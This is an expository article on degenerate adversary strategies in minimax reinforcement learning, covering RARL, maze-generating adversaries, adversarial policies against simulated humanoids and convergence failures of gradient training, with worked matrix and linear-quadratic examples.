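# Degenerate adversary strategies in minimax reinforcement learning and the role of the game objective

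## Training a policy against an adversary

Minimax reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program by setting a second program, the adversary, against it. The first program, called the protagonist, is the one the designer wants to use, and it learns a task such as walking or steering a car. The adversary learns to lower the protagonist's score, for instance by pushing the robot or rearranging the maze it must cross. Researchers use this approach to make the protagonist robust, meaning that it still works under conditions it did not meet in training. In a characteristic failure, the adversary settles on a degenerate strategy, one against which every protagonist policy scores the same or nearly the same, so the protagonist has nothing to learn from.

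Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the program observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because chance affects both the environment and the policy, training aims to maximize the expected return.

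### The zero-sum Markov game

That description allows only one learner, so any opponent has to count as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In 1994, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* added a second learner by using the Markov game, in which each player has its own set of actions and the next state depends on both players' actions. The paper treats the case of two players with opposite goals, where a single reward function is enough because one player tries to maximise it and the other to minimise it. This is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. L. S. Shapley had defined such games in 1953 as stochastic games, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* gives the definition.

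Write μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and R(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet. The minimax objective is then

max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ].

The inner part of the objective scores a protagonist policy by its return against the adversary that hurts it most, and the outer part picks the policy with the highest score. Littman judges policies this way because most of these games have no policy that is best against every opponent, so ranking policies requires an assumption about which opponent they face. Assuming the worst one favours cautious play. For example, a policy that can force a draw against any opponent ranks above one that beats weak opponents heavily but loses to strong ones.

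In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns the most possible against a given policy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The minimax theorem states that in a zero-sum game, which player has to reveal its policy first makes no difference, as long as the players may randomise. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for games with a single move and finitely many actions.

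Rock-paper-scissors shows why randomising matters. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a player who must announce a fixed move first gets −1, because the opponent picks the move that beats it. If the opponent must announce first, the same player gets 1. When players announce probabilities instead, the order no longer matters. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an expected score of 0 against any reply, and neither side can guarantee more. This score is the value of the game. Shapley extended the result to games with many states, provided that the states and actions are finite and every step has some chance of ending the game. Discounting can replace that last condition because, as Littman points out, γ can stand for the probability that play continues after the current move.

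Littman also showed experimentally that training with the minimax criterion can make a policy harder to exploit. In his toy version of soccer, two players contest a ball on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q, his algorithm for the worst-case objective, and two with ordinary Q-learning, which maximises return without modelling what the opponent might do. All four beat a randomly moving opponent in more than 99% of completed games. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won none of their games against these challengers, while the minimax policies won 35.0% and 37.5%, short of the even split that a fully converged minimax player should reach.

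The minimax policy's caution made it slower to finish games. In 100,000 steps against the random opponent, the Q-learning policy trained against that opponent finished 11,300 games, while its minimax counterpart finished 6,500, with almost the same winning rate. Grid soccer is a fair game in which both sides have the same moves, so even the worst case is a draw. A game between a robot and an adversary that pushes it lacks this symmetry, and the return the protagonist can secure depends on how hard the designer lets the adversary push.

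### Why robots train against adversaries

Most work on physical tasks is motivated by the difficulty of collecting real experience. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites RT-1, a project that needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect roughly 130,000 demonstrations. A simulator provides unlimited practice without breaking hardware, but its motors, contacts and delays do not match the real ones. A policy can earn a high return by exploiting the exact friction and mass of the simulator it trained in, and the robot can then fall over when either changes.

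One common remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings from episode to episode so that the policy has to handle all of them. He and Xu describe a 2018 system that learned to push objects under randomly drawn mass, friction, damping and latency, and then worked on a real robot without further training. However, random draws train the policy for good average performance over the chosen ranges, so it may still fail badly under a few rarely drawn combinations.

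Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aimed at the bad cases directly. The quantity they set out to raise is the conditional value at risk. If ρ is the return under some setting of the physics, and Q_α(ρ) is the value below which the lowest fraction α of returns falls, the quantity is

E[ ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ) ],

which for α = 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of cases. An earlier method, EPOpt, looked for those cases by varying listed parameters such as friction and mass. Pinto and colleagues objected that nobody can list every way in which a simulator may differ from the world. Their alternative rests on an idea from robust control theory, that an error in the model acts on the robot like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, is equivalent to a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. A policy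 that can withstand well-chosen forces should then also withstand many errors that nobody thought to list, and a walker trained on carpet should manage on ice.

There are too many possible forces to try them all, so a second policy, the adversary, learns which ones do the most damage. The limit on its strength plays the role of α. A stronger adversary shifts training further into the tail of bad outcomes, and an adversary with zero strength gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The correspondence is loose because the paper has no formula for converting a force limit into a percentile.

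Adversarial training is now a standard method in robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, includes it among the methods that can narrow mismatches in actuation, perception and dynamics. He and Xu are more reserved, judging that the conservatism of worst-case training helps when the target conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

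### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, is the reference point for most later work. At every time step, both policies observe the same state. The protagonist sets the forces at the robot's joints (or on the cart, in the pendulum task), and the adversary applies forces at points on the body that the designers chose beforehand. The simulator computes the next state from both actions. If the protagonist's reward for the step is r, the adversary's is −r.

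Training alternates between the two. It starts from random weights for both networks and then repeats this cycle:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both policies acting, and update the protagonist to raise its return. Do this a set number of times.
2. Freeze the protagonist. Run new batches, and update the adversary the same number of times or a different one, to lower that return.

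Each half of the cycle moves one player towards a best response to the other, but may not run long enough to reach it. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary can overfit to its particular pushes. Pinto and colleagues updated both players with an existing algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Their baseline was TRPO with no adversary.

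The method was tested on five simulated tasks. The last two columns of the table give the average return, with its standard deviation, of each method's best policy.

| Task | Body | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole hinged on a sliding cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner, six driven joints | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
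| Swimmer | Three-link chain in thick fluid | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Single leg, three driven joints | Foot | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Two-legged walker, six driven joints | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

These figures come from the task with no adversary present. RARL's best policy was about 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, level on the pendulum, and about 1% worse on the other two. The case for RARL looks stronger across repeated runs. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, and the average RARL policy outscored the average baseline policy on all four of the harder tasks. RARL's results on Hopper also varied much less from run to run. So part of the adversary's benefit was more reliable training, which matters for a task like Walker2d, where only a small fraction of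 ordinary runs ends in a stable walk.

To test robustness, the researchers first froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, much as Littman had done with his challengers. The RARL policies performed better than the baseline policies, as expected, since they had been trained against similar opponents. The more informative tests removed the adversary and changed the physics. The researchers took policies trained at standard values and ran them with heavier or lighter bodies and with more or less surface friction. The baseline's return dropped sharply as friction moved away from its training value, and RARL's dropped less. When mass and friction changed together, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations. No adversary had altered mass or friction during training, so these results support the idea that forces can stand in for modelling errors.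 All the tests were run in simulation, so they leave open how far the benefit carries over to a physical robot.

The learned pushes were also easy to interpret. When the cart was at rest and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further in the direction of the lean. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep the pole from falling and risked running off the end of its track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down. Against Hopper, the adversary held the body back in mid-air and lifted it slightly on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip. An adversary used for training should create situations like these, which are hard but in which a better policy would still do better.

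RARL remains in use as a method and as a baseline. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, call it a dominant paradigm. They retrained RARL and three later variants on four simulated tasks, then scored each protagonist against an adversary trained afterwards to defeat it. RARL had a higher average return than two of the variants on all four tasks, and a higher average return than the third on two tasks. These differences are hard to trust with five runs per method. On Hopper-Stand, for example, RARL scored 153 with a standard deviation of 112.

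Despite RARL's popularity, Shapley's guarantee does not apply to it, because the guarantee covers finite games and RARL has continuous forces and neural networks. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, note that an equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find in such problems, and alternating updates may fail to converge to one.

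### What the adversary controls and what earns it reward

Since 2017, researchers have given the adversary four kinds of control. In RARL and its descendants, the adversary applies forces to a robot's body. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020), it designs the environment, for example by placing the walls and goal of a maze. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025), it plays the protagonist's teammate in a cooperative game. In games between language models, it writes text, either prompts meant to elicit a bad answer or problems for the protagonist to solve.

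The basic versions of all four use the reward rule from RARL, where the adversary is "rewarded only for the failure of the protagonist". Pinto and colleagues infer that such an adversary will learn to supply hard examples, and they compare it to hard-example mining, which trains an image classifier on the pictures it gets wrong. But every picture in a training set comes with a correct label, so the classifier can learn from even the hardest one. A force that no policy could withstand has no correct response, yet it earns the adversary as much reward as one that a better policy could have withstood, and often more.

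Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the protagonist from achieving the task. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that in a zero-sum game the largest permitted disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice. Wu and colleagues plotted the states that a simulated walker passed through during RARL training and found them skewed towards a low torso, poor posture and almost no forward speed. Dennis and colleagues trace the problem to the objective, because a minimax adversary has no incentive to guide the protagonist's learning and may make the environment arbitrarily hard or even unsolvable.

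In the pendulum and Hopper experiments, the most damaging pushes were ones that a better policy could counter. The minimax objective does not require this, because it rewards the adversary when the protagonist fails, even if the protagonist can learn nothing from the failure.

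## Why the minimax objective rewards unsolvable tasks

To say exactly when an adversary strategy ν is degenerate, take the expected return R(μ, ν) from the minimax objective and define the spread of ν as

max over μ of R(μ, ν) − min over μ of R(μ, ν).

The spread is the gap between the best and the worst that any protagonist policy could do against ν. ν is exactly degenerate if the spread is zero, and nearly degenerate if it is small compared with the range of returns in the whole game. Near degeneracy is often just as bad in practice, because returns vary by chance from episode to episode, which hides small differences between policies.

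The spread is measured over every policy the protagonist could have, so a strategy that defeats the current protagonist in every episode is not degenerate if some other policy would do better against it. Whether a strategy is degenerate also doesn't depend on how low the return is. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the even mix of moves has a spread of zero, and a protagonist that only ever met it would learn nothing. This strategy does little harm, though, because the adversary has a reason to leave it. If the protagonist drifts towards rock, the adversary does better by playing paper, which gives the protagonist something to learn. When Lauffer and colleagues ran adversarial training on this game, both players kept switching between the three moves. A degenerate strategy does damage when it also yields the lowest return in the game, because the adversary can then never gain by leaving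 it.

### The argument

The case against the minimax objective rests on three premises:

1. The adversary has an option, ν₀, that brings the return down to the lowest value in the game, m, whatever the protagonist does.
2. The adversary's reward is minus the protagonist's return.
3. The adversary's learning algorithm finds the strategies that earn it the most.

No strategy can push the return below m, so ν₀ is a best response to every protagonist policy. An adversary that optimises well will therefore end up playing ν₀ or something equally damaging. The inner minimum of R(μ, ν) over ν then equals m for every μ, so the minimax objective scores an untrained network the same as an expert. Either of them forms a Nash equilibrium with ν₀, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so even solving the game perfectly does not favour the expert.

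*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) makes the same point about safety tasks, where the only goal is to avoid failure. In its example, an adversary sets the weather and the starting speed of a self-driving car. It can choose a snowstorm so severe and a speed so high that the car is certain to lose its grip. Doing nothing is then as good as any other response, and a car that trains only on this scenario never learns to drive in good weather. According to the paper, RARL implicitly assumes that the task remains feasible under the worst disturbance.

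The same tie stops the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient methods, such as the TRPO algorithm that Pinto and colleagues used, run a batch of episodes, then make actions that led to above-average returns more likely and those that led to below-average returns less likely. When every episode returns m, no action is above or below average, so the update is zero. Equivalently, the return against ν₀ is constant in the network's weights, so its gradient is zero.

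### A game with three columns

Lauffer and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The protagonist picks a row of a matrix and the adversary picks a column at the same time. Each entry is the protagonist's return.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the original cooperative game, both players receive the number in the table. A matching pair (A with C, or B with D) gives both 1, a mismatch gives both 0, and E gives both −1 whichever row is played. A partner who cared about the score would not play E. Adversarial training reverses the sign of the column player's reward, which makes E its best choice against either row.

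Let q be the probability that the protagonist plays A. Its expected return is q against C, 1 − q against D, and −1 against E. The worst of the three returns is always −1, so every value of q is equally good under the minimax objective.

Without column E, the worst return is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which peaks at 0.5 when q = 0.5. A protagonist that always plays A can guarantee only 0, because the adversary answers with D. By learning to mix A and B evenly, the protagonist can raise that guarantee to 0.5. With E in the game, learning to do this doesn't improve the worst-case return.

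The signal fades gradually as the adversary moves towards E. Suppose the adversary plays C, D and E with probabilities c, d and e. The protagonist's return is

cq + d(1 − q) − e,

and its slope with respect to q is c − d. Because c and d add up to 1 − e, the slope can never be larger in size than 1 − e. If the adversary plays E 99% of the time, going from always A to always B changes the return by at most 0.01.

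Early in training, the protagonist can still learn while the adversary uses C and D. If the protagonist plays A too often, the adversary will shift from C towards D, the slope will turn negative, and the protagonist will move back towards an even mix. But E earns the adversary at least one point more than either other column at every value of q, so the adversary is likely to abandon C and D quickly. After that, nothing keeps q near one half.

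### Objections to the premises

Many games, such as Littman's grid soccer, give the adversary no option that defeats every policy. In games that do, a designer can remove such options. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system where a language model, GPT-5.2, writes both training environments and policies as Python programs. Each round, the model proposes several altered versions of the current environment, and the system uses a plain minimax reward, keeping the version where the current mixture of policies succeeds least often. The model has to build environments from helper functions that guarantee a feasible task, and the system never uses an environment that breaks the rules.

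Under these conditions the adversary produced a working curriculum. The policies improved as the mazes grew from empty grids to large layouts with several locked doors whose keys the agent had to fetch in order. The final mixture solved three standard test mazes in every episode and scored 0.71 out of 1 in a simulated town where it had not trained. These figures come from only two runs, and the test mazes were much simpler than the ones the system had generated.

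I don't think COvolve refutes this, since it uses hand-written checks to exclude infeasible environments, which the objective does not do. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that unconstrained generation can produce such environments, and they wrote separate checks for each domain. A program can easily confirm that a path through a grid exists, but finding out whether any policy could keep a legged robot upright under a given force is much harder. So and colleagues note that computing the exact set of feasible conditions is intractable for complex systems, and that designers therefore do not know it in advance.

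Another objection is that few real opponents gain exactly what the protagonist loses. Other drivers, for instance, do not profit from a crash. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated robots. They kept to zero-sum games partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. However, the adversary's reward need not describe anyone's motives, because its purpose is to obtain a guarantee. A policy with a worst-case return of v will earn at least v on average against any opponent in the game, whatever that opponent's goal. This guarantee is the main attraction of minimax training, but it is empty when v equals m, because every policy earns at least m anyway.

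The premise that the adversary optimises well is the easiest to doubt, since the adversary is usually a neural network with the same learning difficulties as the protagonist. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an adversary can fall short when it alters the protagonist's reward function within a fixed budget. Some alterations only move reward between steps and leave the best behaviour unchanged. Updates in those directions barely lower the worst-case return, so training settles before the adversary finds the worst case. Removing these directions substantially raised the protagonist's worst-case return in a grid maze.

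A weak adversary might also miss an unbeatable option, but relying on this would mean that any improvement in the adversary's learning made the protagonist worse. Unbeatable options are often easy to find, and sometimes an adversary plays them before it has learned anything. While developing their maze generator, Dennis and colleagues tried a version that chose the contents of the grid tile by tile. It performed badly, and they suspected that its random early layouts were too often impossible for any agent to learn from.

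If the protagonist fails a solvable maze, the adversary receives the same reward as it would for an unsolvable one. The objective therefore favours unsolvable mazes only once the protagonist starts to solve the solvable ones. Against a weak protagonist, even an adversary that optimises perfectly may keep producing some solvable tasks.

### The minimax runs in mazes and on a hopper

Dennis and colleagues ran minimax adversaries as a baseline for their own method, which rewards the adversary for regret. In their maze task, the adversary places the protagonist's starting point and the goal on a 13-by-13 grid, then has 50 turns to place walls. The protagonist sees only the five-by-five patch around it. It earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, less for a slow route, and 0 if it never arrives. The adversary can make a maze unsolvable with just two walls by putting the goal in a corner, because the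 protagonist can't move diagonally and the border of the grid blocks the other two sides.

The minimax adversary produced mazes with unreachable goals. The researchers measured learning by the shortest-path length of the mazes the protagonist solved. Under minimax training, this length stayed close to that of protagonists trained on randomly generated mazes. Using a small population of adversaries and protagonists instead of one of each made little difference. On two difficult hand-designed test mazes, the minimax protagonists solved 10% of trials on one and none on the other, while the protagonists trained on random mazes solved no trials on either. The minimax protagonists did significantly worse than the others on simple grids with 50 scattered blocks.

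This failure is milder than the argument implies, since the protagonists learned about as much as they would have from random mazes. The tie between hard and impossible mazes and the choice of settings may each explain part of the difference. For the path-length comparison, Dennis and colleagues tried many configurations of each method and kept the one whose protagonist solved the longest paths. For minimax training, that choice favours configurations in which the adversary was poor at minimising the protagonist's reward.

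The result on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was more severe. The adversary added a torque to each joint at every time step. The protagonist first trained alone for 100 iterations. Over the next 300 iterations, the researchers raised the adversary's torque limit from 0.1 to 1.0 times the protagonist's, and then left it there. After the limit reached 1.0, the protagonist's return fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The minimax policy also performed poorly when the researchers later varied the robot's physical properties.

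Equal strength is probably so destructive because it lets the adversary stop the protagonist from driving a joint both ways. If the two torques add and the adversary pushes a joint at full strength in one direction, the protagonist can cancel the push but not reverse it, so the net torque lies between 0 and twice the protagonist's maximum. If the adversary is limited to 0.1 times the protagonist's maximum, the net torque lies between −0.9 and 1.1 times that maximum, and the protagonist can still drive the joint both ways. The adversary did not need to react to the robot to do this, and in this experiment its only input was the time step.

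Dennis and colleagues conclude that the full-strength adversary could make the task unsolvable. The training curve fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because a return of zero shows only that this protagonist failed, and another policy might have kept the robot moving.

### No learning, arbitrary behaviour and excessive caution

A protagonist that meets an unbeatable adversary from the start may learn nothing. Lauffer and colleagues report a case in STORM, a grid game in which two agents collect red or green coins and score when their colours match. They trained one protagonist with a partner whose reward was the negative of the protagonist's, and it finished training with a return of 0. They then tested it with partners that were still adversarial but had to play sensibly. Its return was again 0, because the training partner's self-sabotage had kept it from learning even the basic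 task. A policy that had trained with a copy of itself scored 0.96 against one of these sensible adversaries.

If the protagonist already has some skill, or if training continues for a long time, its behaviour can become arbitrary. All policies earn the same return, so nothing corrects a change for the worse. Updates are rarely exactly zero because the algorithm works from noisy estimates, so the weights can drift. Secondary terms in the training objective can also dominate. For example, many algorithms add a small bonus for randomness in the policy, and when the return is flat, only this bonus is left to optimise. The Hopper protagonist may have lost skills in this way, since it had practised alone before the adversary was introduced. But Dennis and colleagues do not report how well it could hop at that point, so it may have had little skill to lose.

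Excessive caution is different because the protagonist does learn, and what it learns is the correct answer to a worst case that may rarely occur. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with two policies and two environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious policy** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bold policy** | 100 | −1 |

The cautious policy's worst result is 0 and the bold policy's is −1, so the minimax objective selects the cautious policy, even though it scores 100 points less in environment 1 and only 1 point more in environment 2. If p is the probability of environment 2, the bold policy has the higher average when 100(1 − p) − p is above 0, which means p is below about 99%.

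The minimax rule does not use the probability p. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the rule for decisions in which nobody knows the probabilities, and a designer who had no idea of them could defend the cautious choice. But most robot designers know something about them, such as that snowstorms are less common than dry roads.

Environment 2 is also nearly degenerate, since its spread is 1 in a game whose returns range over 101 points. When all policies score almost the same in the worst case, the small remaining difference determines what the protagonist learns. In the snowstorm example, every response ends in a crash, so all policies tie. If the reward also included a tiny penalty for using the controls, doing nothing would become the single best policy, and an adversary that always chose the storm would reliably teach the protagonist to do nothing.

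An adversary that is far from degenerate can also make the protagonist cautious. In Lauffer and colleagues' version of the game of chicken, each player can yield or press on. If the other player yields, the protagonist earns 0 for yielding and 1 for pressing on. If the other player presses on, the protagonist earns −1 for yielding and −10 for pressing on. The adversary always presses on, and the difference between −1 and −10 gives the protagonist a strong signal to yield. Pressing on would earn the protagonist more on average only if the other player yielded more than 90% of the time. Banning unbeatable options would not change this outcome, because pressing on is a sensible move for a player who expects the protagonist to yield. Remedies for caution have to limit how often or how strongly the adversary can impose its worst case.

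### Strategies that only look degenerate

A protagonist can be temporarily unable to learn from a maze that is solvable. Suppose the shortest route takes 30 steps through several turns, the protagonist has 250 steps, and its current policy never reaches the goal. Every episode returns 0, as it would in a sealed maze, and small changes to the policy also return 0, so the protagonist has no way to get from its current policy to one that sometimes succeeds. Under Dennis and colleagues' reward formula, though, a policy that took the shortest route would earn about 0.89, so the spread is large and the maze is not degenerate.

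A solvable task can still be too hard to be useful for training. Sygkounas and colleagues used environments that were solvable by construction and asked the language model to write a policy directly for the hardest one in each domain. It could revise the policy several times but had no practice on easier environments, and it failed every time. Policies developed through the sequence of easier environments had some success. Some recent methods choose tasks by what the protagonist can currently learn from them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, favours levels that the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. If the agent's success rate is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for a level the agent always fails, even if another policy could solve it.

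Failures alone therefore cannot show that a task is degenerate. As So and colleagues point out, one safe run in a deterministic task proves that the conditions are feasible, but an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is weak. One of their tests starts a simulated hopper near a small gap between two platforms. A standard curriculum method failed to keep the robot safe, which could have suggested that the gap was impossible. With their own method, the robot spent about a third of its practice on the gap and eventually learned to recover.

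Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that look even more like degenerate ones. In one of their games, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker to cross a line. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as long. The new blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of episodes by lying on the ground in a contorted pose, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. In many of these episodes, the runner fell over without any contact.

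To find out how the blocker was winning while lying on the floor, the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker's body with a fixed, typical starting position. With this change, the runner beat that blocker in 99% of episodes. It did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

Two runner policies that differed only in what they could see won 14% and 99% of the time against the same adversary. The spread in win rates across runner policies is at least 85 percentage points, so the adversary's strategy is far from degenerate. The adversary found a real flaw in the runner, which controls its own body poorly when it sees certain poses. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the flaw, because a limp blocker and a randomly moving one each won less than 1% of episodes.

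Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting. However, new adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping them.

Lauffer and colleagues describe an adversary whose behaviour looks far more ordinary. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score, it stands in front of the plate dispenser. Its partner cannot serve soup without plates, so the return is 0 however well the partner cooks. In a version of STORM where the agents cannot see each other, the adversary collects no coins. The researchers paired this adversary with seven protagonists trained with different methods, whose training returns had ranged from 0 to 0.98. All seven scored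 0, so the test could not show which was more robust.

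## Is the learner or the objective at fault?

When adversarial training produces a useless protagonist, the cause may be either the game or the training. In an objective failure, the bad outcome is a correct solution of the game as specified, so better optimisation does not remove it, and the designer has to change the payoffs or place new limits on the players. In a learner failure, the bad outcome is not a solution of the game, and a better learning algorithm would avoid it without any change to the game.

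"Bad" here means bad by a standard outside the game, such as how well a robot walks on ordinary ground. A game can have both good and bad solutions. In the snowstorm example, where all policies tie, a lucky run might still end with an expert driver. A run that ends with an untrained network is an objective failure.

### Four tests

The most direct test is to shrink the problem until someone can solve it exactly, and then compare the trained policies with the solution. In zero-sum games the usual measure of the gap is exploitability,

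[ max over μ′ of R(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of R(μ, ν′) ] / 2,

which is half of what the two players together could gain by switching to best responses. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. A positive value means that training stopped short of a solution. If exploitability is zero and the protagonist is still useless, the objective is at fault. In the matrix game with the ruinous column E, for example, any protagonist paired with E has an exploitability of zero, because both terms equal −1.

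Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exploitability exactly for five games with millions of distinct decision points, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Robot simulators have continuous states and forces, so exact solutions can be computed only for very simple systems.

Another test is to change the adversary's payoff and retrain with the same algorithm, networks and budget. Dennis and colleagues did this when they replaced the minimax payoff with regret. If the protagonist then learns, the old payoff may have been at fault, but the new one may only be easier for a flawed learner to handle.

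The reverse test is to keep the payoff and change the learner. If a different algorithm finds a protagonist with a higher worst-case return, we can conclude that the original protagonist was not a solution without knowing the true one. If many algorithms reach the same bad outcome, the objective is the more likely cause, although the algorithms may share a weakness.

Poorly chosen settings can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. Many researchers believed that generic policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information, so they built specialised algorithms instead. Rudolph and colleagues compared four of these algorithms with three generic methods over 7,000 training runs, and the specialised algorithms did not outperform the generic ones. One explanation they offer is that earlier comparisons gave the generic methods too small an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness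 in the policy.

The last test freezes one player, which turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the other. If a new protagonist learns to do well against a frozen adversary, that adversary's strategy was not degenerate. If every new protagonist fails, the result is ambiguous, because a successful strategy may exist that training did not find. This test would have been more informative about the Hopper run than its training curve was. Freezing the protagonist and training a new adversary estimates the protagonist's worst-case return, which is also needed to compare learners.

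### Circling the equilibrium

A game in which each player chooses one number illustrates a failure caused only by the learner. The protagonist chooses x, the adversary chooses y, and the protagonist's return is xy. If x is not 0, the adversary can make the return arbitrarily low by choosing a large y of the opposite sign. Choosing x = 0 guarantees a return of 0, so it is the only optimal choice under the minimax objective. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

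Suppose both players follow their gradients at the same time, with step size η. The return rises with x at rate y and with y at rate x, so the updates are

x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as when they started. They spiral outward, completing a lap roughly every 63 steps. The return swings between positive and negative as they circle, whereas a degenerate adversary would produce a flat return.

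*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves this growth rate. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous updates diverge in such games at any step size. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With η = 0.01 and ten times as many steps, the distance still grows by about 65%.

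RARL alternates its updates, so the adversary responds to x′ instead of x. In this game, alternation keeps x² + y² + ηxy constant, so the players circle the equilibrium indefinitely. With η = 0.1, their distance from it varies by about 5%. Their average position converges to the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate for such averages after T steps, in games with an equilibrium that uses every option. But robot designers usually deploy a single policy from the run, and averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average their behaviour.

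The divergence came entirely from the learner, since a small change to the learner removes it while the payoff stays the same. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then returns to its starting point and takes a step using that gradient. In the xy game with η = 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by (1 − η²)² + η² = 0.9901 per step, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times closer to it. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) gives step sizes for which the method converges in a broader class of games of this form.

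### RARL on a system that has a good solution

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tested RARL on linear-quadratic control, the simplest standard model of a controlled machine. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. In their one-dimensional example, the state x, the protagonist's action u and the adversary's action w follow

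next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

and the cost of each step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The protagonist minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary for its effort, in place of a hard force limit.

Both players use policies proportional to the state, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so learning means adjusting two numbers, K and L. Each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. Otherwise, a disturbance never dies out. At the equilibrium, K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, the factor is 0.36, so the system is stable. Since the game has a good solution, the learner is at fault if it doesn't find it.

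Zhang and colleagues showed that RARL can fail to reach the equilibrium in two ways, even with exact gradients. In the first, they started from K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the factor is 0.63 and the system is stable. RARL then froze K and trained the adversary. Against this K, the adversary can always gain more by raising L, and once L passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit. The cost is then no longer finite, so training cannot continue. Yet the adversary's strategy was not degenerate, because the equilibrium value of K would have kept the factor at 0.60 against L = 2.5.

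The other run started from K = −6.6, which can withstand any adversary. The adversary's best response is L = −2.56, and the system stays stable. RARL then froze this adversary and trained the protagonist. The frozen adversary applies a force of 2.56x whatever the protagonist does. It incurs a penalty of 13.6x² per step for this force, while the protagonist's penalty for the state is only x². The protagonist therefore gains from a large state, and its best response is to let the system become unstable. A step size of one ten-billionth did not prevent this, because the problem comes from optimising fully against an opponent that cannot react.

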